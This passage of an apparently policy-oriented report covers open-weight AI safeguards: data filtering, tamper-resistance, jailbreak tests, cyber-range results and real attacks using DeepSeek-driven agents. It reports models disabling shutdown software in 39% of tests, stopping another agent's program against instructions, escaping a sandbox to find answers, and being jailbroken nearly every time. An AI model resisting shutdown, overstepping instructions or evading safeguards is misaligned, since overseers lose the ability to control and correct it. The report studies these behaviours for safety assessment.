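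The filtered models then faced a much harsher attack than most earlier defences had, with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology text. They resisted it more than ten times as well as the best methods applied after training. Retraining on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the post-training defences. TAR had failed this same kind of test, and the filtered models' result is good evidence that the knowledge was missing rather than hidden.

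O'Brien and colleagues detected no loss of general ability in tests of common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension, 53 academic subjects outside biology, and school and college biology. But the models were weak to begin with. They stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public biology test, only four points above the score from always picking the longest answer. A strong model has more specialist ability to lose, and standard benchmarks may not detect the loss.

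O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not a large amount in absolute terms. One attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour, and anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They argue that the attacker's main difficulty is finding good training text. The WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than that harmless stand-in.

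The argument is plausible for a novice, who would be using the model because they lack the expertise to recognise the right material. It is much weaker for a state laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues also admit that nobody knows how good the attacker's text has to be.

### When the user supplies the text

A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned in training if that information is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well. An open model connected to a search engine or a folder of papers could get much of the missing knowledge the same way.

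They partly closed the gap with *circuit breaking*, further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. Models trained this way failed the questions even when the text they were given contained the answer. But circuit breaking lasted no better than other post-training methods, and none of the defences survived hostile retraining combined with supplied text.

This gap may matter less than it seems. If the dangerous text is easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. But finding a paper isn't the same as understanding it, and an expert searches better than a beginner. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, so a model ignorant of virology might make poor use of a virology library, but they knew of no direct test in large models. Answering a multiple-choice question with the answer in the accompanying summary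 is a very easy version of the task, so the result shows that the gap exists but not how much a filtered model could help with a long laboratory project.

The limit is also useful, because a vaccine laboratory that downloads a filtered model can supply its own papers and recover some of what the filter removed.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, expecting this to strengthen the filter. It didn't help noticeably, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' hazard scores, perhaps because even false information about biology taught them how to guess answers to biology questions.

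### Finer filters and larger claims in 2026

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. A gardening article may contain two sentences about a poison, and a document filter must either keep those sentences or discard the whole article. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. With token filtering, a classifier marks the unwanted tokens, and training either ignores them when adjusting the weights or blanks them out.

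The researchers couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and about as well as before on other subjects. Its written answers to common health questions were ten times less likely to be correct. Simply removing documents had a milder effect.

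Rathi and Radford's headline figure is a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that their filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the slowdown was about thirtyfold. These figures measure how little medicine the model learned, not how much computation an attacker would need to restore that knowledge. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times more robust to hostile training than a leading unlearning method, which is a large but much smaller gain.

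Models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models, which counters an old objection to filtering, that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Earlier studies had found the opposite for toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because producing an insult takes no special knowledge, so a model can do it whatever its developers filter out, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents.

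In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of the training data and also inserted training steps that made the model worse at predicting it. To make a 1-billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Strengthening the added steps also made the model somewhat worse on text it was still supposed to handle well, though this trade-off improved as the models grew.

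Combining the two routes is promising. Casper and colleagues had suggested running resistance training during pre-training, because the finished model is hard to change. But DETER is a small demonstration on a harmless subject, and TAR also looked strong until outsiders reran the attacks.

### From 7 billion parameters to 671 billion

DeepSeek-R1 has nearly 100 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and over 370 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest model. Filtering could plausibly work better or worse at that size.

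Rathi and Radford found that filtering training data became steadily more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. This happened even though the larger models were trained on more text, and therefore on more unwanted material that the filter had missed. They also found that even a poor classifier could work well if it removed too much rather than too little.

The concern is that a filter will let more hazardous text through as the training collection grows. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of a collection is hazardous and the filter misses 1% of that. It would let through 5.5 million hazardous tokens from a collection of 550 billion, and 150 million from a collection of 15 trillion. The larger figure is about as much distinct text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks. A larger model may also learn more from each example. Casper and colleagues say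 it is unclear whether larger models need increasingly thorough filters.

OpenAI's biology tests detected no substantial effect from the mild filter used for gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 117 billion parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts gpt-oss as an example of developers adopting tamper-resistance techniques, and correctly notes that its retrained versions stayed below OpenAI's danger threshold. However, OpenAI's tests give no reason to credit the filter for that. A stricter filter might do better on a model this size.

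Developers have released specialised biological models trained on filtered data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering "the safeguard of choice" for such models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and those of the protein model ESM3 excluded a large set of viral proteins from the open version's training data. Such data are easy to filter because they are labelled by organism. Even so, other researchers improved some of Evo 2's worrying abilities by retraining it on the missing genomes.

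### Why hacking is harder to filter

Knowledge about dangerous pathogens is found in a fairly small and recognisable set of documents. A company can remove these from the training data and still sell a model that writes contracts and software. Hacking, by contrast, mostly uses ordinary programming skill, because a model has to understand how a program works both to find a flaw and to repair it.

A filter strict enough to limit hacking ability would probably have to remove material on how software fails, how networks operate and how to test code, which many people want a model to know. If it removed only openly malicious material, a model that programs well could still work out much of what was missing. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss support this, since the model failed its hacking tasks mainly through poor execution, which better general training would fix.

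TAR's cyber results are weak evidence that a safeguard can remove offensive cyber ability while preserving coding skill. The model lost hazardous knowledge as measured by multiple-choice questions, but the test of what it retained used academic questions rather than practical programming. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. They also report that filtering has failed for some narrow science topics, so a filter that works across biology may not work for every dangerous part of it. Moonshot and Tencent reduced the cyber ability of open models in late 2026, but a developer that wants a first-rate coding model has no comparable ready-made filter for cyber.

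### Were the safeguards available but unused?

Tamirisa and colleagues had published the code for TAR, their tamper-resistance method, before DeepSeek released R1. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a December 2024 preprint, had cast doubt on TAR's durability a month before R1's release. A DeepSeek engineer who had read both papers would have had good reason not to use TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparisons because they considered it expensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it damaged fluency.

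Filtering training data was a known idea, and OpenAI had already built a weapons filter for GPT-4o. But the best evidence that filtering survives retraining did not come out until August 2025. DeepSeek would have had to filter the data before it pre-trained V3's base model in 2024, because it made R1 by training that model further. By the time anyone saw how well R1 reasoned, filtering would have meant pre-training a new base model.

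| Method | What a developer could use in January 2025 | What it can use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsed attacks (TAR and similar) | Public code, shown on an 8-billion-parameter model and already broken by outside testers | More variants, still good for only several hundred steps in outside tests |
| Pre-training data filtering | Blocklists and simple classifiers, with little evidence of how long the effect lasted | A public method tested at 6.9 billion parameters, plus token filters tested at 1.8 billion |
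| Circuit breaking | Published, but easily undone by retraining | A useful addition to filtering, especially against supplied text, and still easily undone |
| Suppression during pre-training (DETER) | Not yet published | A demonstration at 1 billion parameters, with public code |

The excuse is weaker for a developer that began pre-training a new model after August 2025. Cost isn't much of an obstacle. The cost of filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so it shrinks as a share of the budget when models grow. At the rate O'Brien and colleagues reported, filtering 15 trillion tokens would take about 79,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $200,000 at $2.50 an hour. OpenAI used more than 25 times as many chip-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model.

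Filtering training data has other, less visible drawbacks. Specialists have to decide what counts as hazardous in every language the data contains. Removing too much may make the model less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers, and the company may not learn that its filter failed until the end of a long and expensive training run. *Beyond the Binary* calls built-in safeguards for open models early-stage and technically demanding, which was still a fair description in 2026 for a model of several hundred billion parameters. Tse and colleagues nonetheless rank filtering among the most durable defences available, though they add that research has not established which training text produces which abilities.

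A developer may have filtered its data without saying so, which also makes it hard to prove that a developer did not filter. Casper and colleagues reviewed ten model families and found that the developers of six reported some safety-related data selection. Alibaba described its selection for Qwen3 in one to three sentences. Some of these reports covered later training instead of pre-training, where selection would matter most for tamper resistance. The documents for DeepSeek's R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 did not mention safety-related data selection, and DeepSeek's later list of what it filters out does not include weapons knowledge.

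Even in late 2026, a developer that reported "filtering" had not necessarily filtered for particular harms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters aimed at particular harms to future training. Other developers have focused on separate software. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open model that screens text and images. Like the filter that DeepSeek recommended for R1, it protects only the services that choose to run it.

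The complaint that developers left available safeguards unused is therefore wrong about tamper-resistance training at any date so far, and about filtering aimed at hacking. It is fair about biology filtering from late 2025, if the developer was starting a new model and had the money, although the method was promising but unproven at frontier scale. A company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek could have reduced the uncertainty by training two small models, one with the filter and one without, and attacking both before committing to the large run. O'Brien and colleagues made this comparison with borrowed computing time and donated chips.

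## Outside tests of the strongest open models in 2026

In 2026, Chinese companies released large models that anyone could download. DeepSeek published V4-Pro in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Each was the strongest open model, or close to it, when it appeared. Outsiders tested all three within weeks, and by the autumn security researchers were also finding DeepSeek's models used in real attacks.

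Neither capability tests nor refusal tests measure harm, which also depends on who uses the model and against whom.

### What the developers published

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4-Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two whose questions are not public. On CAISI's combined scale, which covers science, mathematics and programming as well as hacking, V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 460 points. At that gap, V4-Pro would solve about 7% of tasks hard enough that GPT-5.5 solves half.

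Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. It reported no results on hacking ability, agent hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web. Yet Z.ai helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, which recommends standardised tests for open models as capable as the best closed ones.

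Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists more than 30 benchmark results for coding, office work, reasoning and vision, but none measures a dangerous capability or a refusal rate. The post warns that K3 may "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" and advises users who need firm limits to write them into the model's instructions. This warning is useful, though Moonshot presents the behavior as a product quirk. Moonshot later released a technical report with the weights.

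At launch, then, neither Z.ai nor Moonshot had given the public any results on what its model could do for an attacker.

### How readily the models complied

In May, FAR.AI researchers sent V4-Pro harmful requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every plain request, but attempts to get around its refusals succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field. While complying, V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ordinary ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

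In the Heron example's terms, the compliance rate $c$ rose from 0 to almost 1, but the test did not establish the competence rate $s$, because fluent, detailed answers may still be wrong.

FAR.AI ran the whole test through DeepSeek's official API. In DeepSeek's own tests, its filter had stopped most jailbreaks of R1. Either DeepSeek did not apply such a filter to V4-Pro's API, which seems more likely, or the filter failed. In both cases, customers of the hosted model had little more protection than people who downloaded it.

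The results for GLM-5.2 are more mixed. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried on agents running GLM-5.2 succeeded, a clear improvement on the DeepSeek models of 2025. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) and stated no malicious purpose, it refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

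SaferAI, a safety non-profit, reported in August that GLM-5.2 refused none of the group's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or weapons). SaferAI ran the tests through the public API, so the results apply to a hosted version, which the host could have protected with filters.

The two sets of results are compatible. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse requests with openly malicious wording, but not tasks that a professional security tester might also set. It is hard for any developer to make a model refuse attackers without also refusing defenders. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark, and a model that strict would also frustrate people who defend networks. Those refusals also weaken SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 on hacking, since SaferAI had no complete hacking score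 for Opus 4.7.

In July, Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, got two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, said it was reviewing the findings and welcomed outside testing. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that FAR.AI also bypassed the safeguards of Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, raising its compliance from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%.

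For downloadable models, CAISI treats all such figures as a lower bound on the ease of misuse.

### The gap in hacking ability

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking abilities of open and closed models. For each open model, the institute identified the earlier closed model it most resembled and counted the months between their releases.

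It used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as cryptography or working out how a program functions without its source code. The easiest suit a technical person with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The second was a *cyber range*, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. The main range, called The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs.

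| Open model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Gap | Closest closed model on The Last Ones | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

UK AISI summarised this as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. This slightly understates how far behind V4-Pro is, because on the range it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and itself behind the closed frontier. The institute gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

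An independent evaluation by CAISI supports the short-task figure for GLM-5.2. It used different tests, including 285 difficult hacking puzzles and a benchmark of flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

Private testers were more divided. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws. But Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found comparable technical depth only on bounded tasks. GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, on which Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. Task length explains most of the disagreement, since the open models had nearly caught up on single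 steps but lagged at stringing many together.

UK AISI could not tell whether the open models stalled on the range because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. The difference matters a great deal for judging the danger. The range tests models working alone, but criminals have no reason to use them that way and could supply the plan themselves.

The institute also did little to bring out the open models' best performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task but complied after a few repeat attempts. The open models were cheaper by more than the difference in skill might suggest. At advertised prices, a full range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

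#### Reading a gap in months

The four-month gap means that GLM-5.2 reached in June a level that closed models had reached in February. It does not mean that defenders have four months before today's best closed abilities become downloadable. In April, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever measured. If the old lag holds, open models will match them between August and November 2026, but it will take longer if those jumps are harder to copy than earlier ones. UK AISI says its result does not predict which will happen.

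It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, and the science scores show why, with hardly any gap between the open and closed models. CAISI gave V4-Pro 90% on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and Opus 4.6 91%. V4-Pro was two points ahead on a second science benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored about the same on GPQA as Opus 4.8, a closed model that beat it easily at hacking. However, so many models now score around 90% on GPQA that it barely distinguishes them.

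No government body published a test of how much these models would help someone with dangerous biology. CAISI used biology questions to measure whether GLM-5.2 complied and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct. The closest thing to a capability result is SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. That finding deserves more attention than the refusal figures that made the headlines, though it is weak evidence on its own.

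### Kimi K3 and the eleven days before its weights

Moonshot opened K3 to users of its apps and API on 16 July. It said it was using the time before the weights were released to work out technical details with hosting companies and open-source maintainers. The delay also gave outsiders eleven days of access to the model before the release of the weights.

A week later, UK AISI and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran K3 on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, the benchmark of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact average scores on ExploitBench.

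| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks, out of 41, in which the model gained the power to run any code it liked | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the last column shows what the models can do, not what a paying customer would get. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards.

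K3 completed the whole range once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. At Moonshot's listed prices, each full-length attempt would cost roughly $60 plus output charges, assuming 90% of the input is billed at the lower cached rate. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

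K3's weakness at hacking was a surprise because its general scores had been close to those of the best American models. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on the output of Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests, so that K3 copied Claude's other abilities but not its hacking skills. A White House official had accused Moonshot of such copying. The explanation fits the scores but remains speculation, and K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had put less effort into security training.

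#### What could the test have changed?

The results came out four days before Moonshot's deadline. Neither institute had authority over Moonshot, so they could use the assessment only to persuade the company or warn everyone else.

If K3 had completed the range seven times out of ten, as the best closed model did, Moonshot could not have made a lasting fix to the model in four days. It could have postponed or cancelled the release, with some damage to its reputation, since it had announced a date and lined up partners. Defenders could have begun to prepare, but four days is very little time for a hospital or small firm that takes months to update its systems.

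The institutes' tests could have shown that K3 was too dangerous to release, but they were too narrow to show that it was safe. The institutes had access only to the hosted model, and its hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. CAISI estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The institutes reported no results for biology and none for a retrained version of K3, though OpenAI had run that kind of test on gpt-oss.

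The tests' main finding, that K3 was significantly below the closed frontier, doesn't show how releasing its weights would change what open models can do. K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2, the best open hacking model until then, so publishing its weights would advance the open frontier. But the hosted K3 was already assisting with attacks. With the weights, users could also avoid Moonshot's monitoring and account bans, and retrain the model.

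Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights together with the technical report, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). This sequence was still better than GLM-5.2's. Z.ai put that model's weights online on the first day, CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, and CAISI (2026) published the findings nine days after that. A window like K3's can do more than inform people only if the developer is willing to let it end without a release and gives testers enough time to reach a conclusion. Thinking Machines proposed a similar order of steps in the same month, also without specifying what would stop a release. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks for testing and stronger safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

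### Shutdown and oversight in V4.1 Flash

Outside testers paid much less attention to loss of control than to hacking. The main exception was a set of tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of whether an agent built on the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people.

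Geo News (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including one about blackmail. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a long task, the model also stopped another agent's program to free memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone.

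A single instruction about shutdown cut the rate from 39% to 2%, which is encouraging for careful operators. But a business that sets up an agent to process invoices will probably not think to add one, so 39% is the more relevant figure for that business. The memory incident also suggests that agents do not always keep following an explicit instruction during a long task.

Fangcun tested the model through DeepSeek's public API and said that DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or special access. The test was therefore unusually independent for a Chinese group checking a Chinese model. The main caveat is that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use, probably worse if it behaves well because it thinks it is being watched. V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week after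 its release, so even uncommon misbehaviour could occur often.

These results show what a model tends to do, but they are weak evidence of how much damage it could cause. A similar caution applies to Kimi K3, which escaped an imperfectly sealed test environment to look up the answers, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*.

### DeepSeek in real attacks

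On 29 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that a hacking group linked to China, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used AI agents running mostly on a DeepSeek model. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

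The number of victims is less certain than the number of targets. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations after breaking in, but the true total is very probably higher. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports a company estimate of about 140 compromised targets, which includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

The group used ARTEX, free software that divides an intrusion among several AI agents and keeps a shared record of their findings. A human operator chose the targets and stepped in for important decisions. This arrangement supplies much of what the open models lacked on The Last Ones, because the software keeps track of the long plan and the operator decides what to do when it stalls. The model handles the short steps, at which it is nearly as good as recent closed models. A model that can't finish a simulated attack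 alone can therefore still be very useful in a real one.

An intrusion run by AI agents can be very cheap. In one, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $17 if the model was V4-Pro at the prices UK AISI used for its range runs. A CrowdStrike executive said that hackers typing by hand manage up to 40 commands an hour, and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

Several facts reduce how much of this harm should count against the release of DeepSeek's weights. The techniques were familiar, and in one Greek case the operator supplied keys stolen years before. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes that, according to its documentation, ARTEX can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the attackers could have tried another supplier. Vapor Panda also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify.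 The finding does not establish whether the group ran its own copy of the DeepSeek model or paid for the hosted service. If it used the hosted service, the failure was in monitoring, and DeepSeek could have cut the group off.

The campaign began on the day that V4.1 Flash came out, but nobody has tied it to a particular version.

Researchers who follow Chinese state-affiliated hacking groups think DeepSeek's looser safeguards made a difference. The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 said in August that these groups had more than doubled their attacks since handing routine work to AI. According to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, the firm believes they prefer DeepSeek because it is relatively powerful, cheap and likely to comply with their requests, while the safeguards on Western models take much more effort to get round. TeamT5 could not always identify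 the model, and attacks may have increased for other reasons too. Some Chinese hackers also used ChatGPT.

TeamT5 had not recorded any incident involving Kimi K3, which it thought too expensive for hackers to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for anyone hosting K3. The model was the strongest open one at hacking but had turned up in no known attack, while DeepSeek's models, which had done worse on the range, had turned up in many. K3 had been out for only weeks, but the difference suggests that range scores alone can mislead people about which models attackers are using.

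There is less evidence that open models help defenders, but there is some. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help fight them off. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. His objection is strongest for organisations without security staff. Most of the organisations that K3 could have attacked on its own lack engineers like Hugging Face's, who can set up an open model during an attack.

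## How developers changed their open releases in late 2026

In October 2026, the California research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of how often nine leading Chinese AI companies disclose safety results. SemiAnalysis found published, model-specific safety results for 31 of the 857 models the companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, or 3.6%. Only nine, or 1.1%, had a result by launch day. Some of these companies were already changing how they released open models. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August, and Moonshot, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek made their own changes before the end of the year.

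### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis collected 741 models built for products and 116 research models, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether its weights were available, then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports. It counted only documents that gave a figure or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety did not count.

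The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The companies had presumably published something about the remaining 13, but nothing specific enough to qualify. At most 31 models could have had dangerous-capability results, and the true number is probably much smaller, since a refusal rate or a privacy score is enough to qualify. SemiAnalysis added that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control.

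SemiAnalysis treated each size of a model as a separate release and did not count a main model's results toward its variants. A company that releases one model in ten sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest therefore scores 10%, while a company that releases a single model and publishes one refusal rate scores 100%. For this reason, SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages. The rule makes the total look worse than a count of model families would, but it is defensible because variants can differ a lot. For example, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 solved more than twice as many of the Cybench hacking challenges as the original.

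The 857 releases include closed models as well as open ones, so 3.6% is not the rate for open models. Even if only half of the releases were open and all 31 results belonged to open models, the rate would be about 7%. The count also covers nearly six years, so it can't show whether disclosure improved in 2026.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards for some major launches, but their percentages might also be low if every small variant were counted separately. The count shows that Chinese developers publish very little, but not how much more American developers publish.

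It also measures disclosure, as Baptista points out in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, so companies may have tested models without telling anyone. DeepSeek apparently did so at least once. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relay a South China Morning Post story, based on unnamed sources, that the company had completed a frontier risk evaluation and kept the results to itself. The evaluation's scope and timing are unknown, so outsiders can't tell which models it covered.

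### Z.ai's two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on 14 August. It said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two months earlier, it had released GLM-5.2's weights on launch day without publishing any results on hacking.

This time Z.ai published scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and spent the two-week delay evaluating the model with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Z.ai also warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it opened the weights. Those warnings were probably the most useful part of the delay, because an organisation that fixes a flaw stays protected from it after the weights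 are public, but they could cover only flaws found in those two weeks.

GLM-5.3's hacking scores meet this report's definition of published testing, so the model improves on its predecessor in this respect. But the benchmarks covered only one dangerous field. SemiAnalysis's finding about frontier text models, which extends to mid-September, implies that Z.ai had not published a full set of results for biology and loss of control by then.

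Before the evaluation had finished, Z.ai also announced at launch that downloads would open in two weeks. A company can postpone an announced date, but a review that begins with one looks more like preparation for release than a decision about whether to release. Z.ai's download restrictions ended after the two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic placed longer-lasting restrictions on their most capable hacking models, which organisations must register to use.

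TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai credited the improvement to later training. GLM-5.2 was already public, so a well-equipped group could have tried to achieve some of the same improvement by training it further.

How dangerous was the model that Z.ai released? The company claimed that it beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key hacking benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Anthropic's own researchers tested the model after its release. They chose 100 tasks at random from an internal benchmark on exploiting flaws in compiled programs and recorded how often each model took full control of what a program did next. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes their results:

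| Model | Weights | Trials with full control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 6% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 0% |

If Anthropic ran each task once, the gap between 4% and 6% could easily be chance. Zero successes in 100 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so the older models may be slightly more capable than the table suggests. Anthropic's researchers nonetheless concluded that GLM-5.3 had clearly crossed a meaningful threshold. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Anthropic's chief executive has argued against open release of strong models, so a result from a second laboratory would be useful.

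If Anthropic's figures are right, about four months after Mythos Preview appeared in April, anyone could download a model that approached its ability on this one test. That is at the early end of the range implied by the UK AI Security Institute's earlier estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Meta also released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August. In April it had promised to publish a preparedness report with every frontier release, open or closed, but Meta decides which of its models count as frontier. Developers were generally loosening their safety commitments at the time. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) listed Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line. The index described Meta's new provisions on loss of control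 as a constructive attempt, though its reviewers found the industry's efforts in that area badly inadequate.

### China's draft export controls

China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September, warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or acquire permissions they were not given. SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capability, and that Beijing's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users. A developer could therefore release a highly capable model without breaking any rule about testing it.

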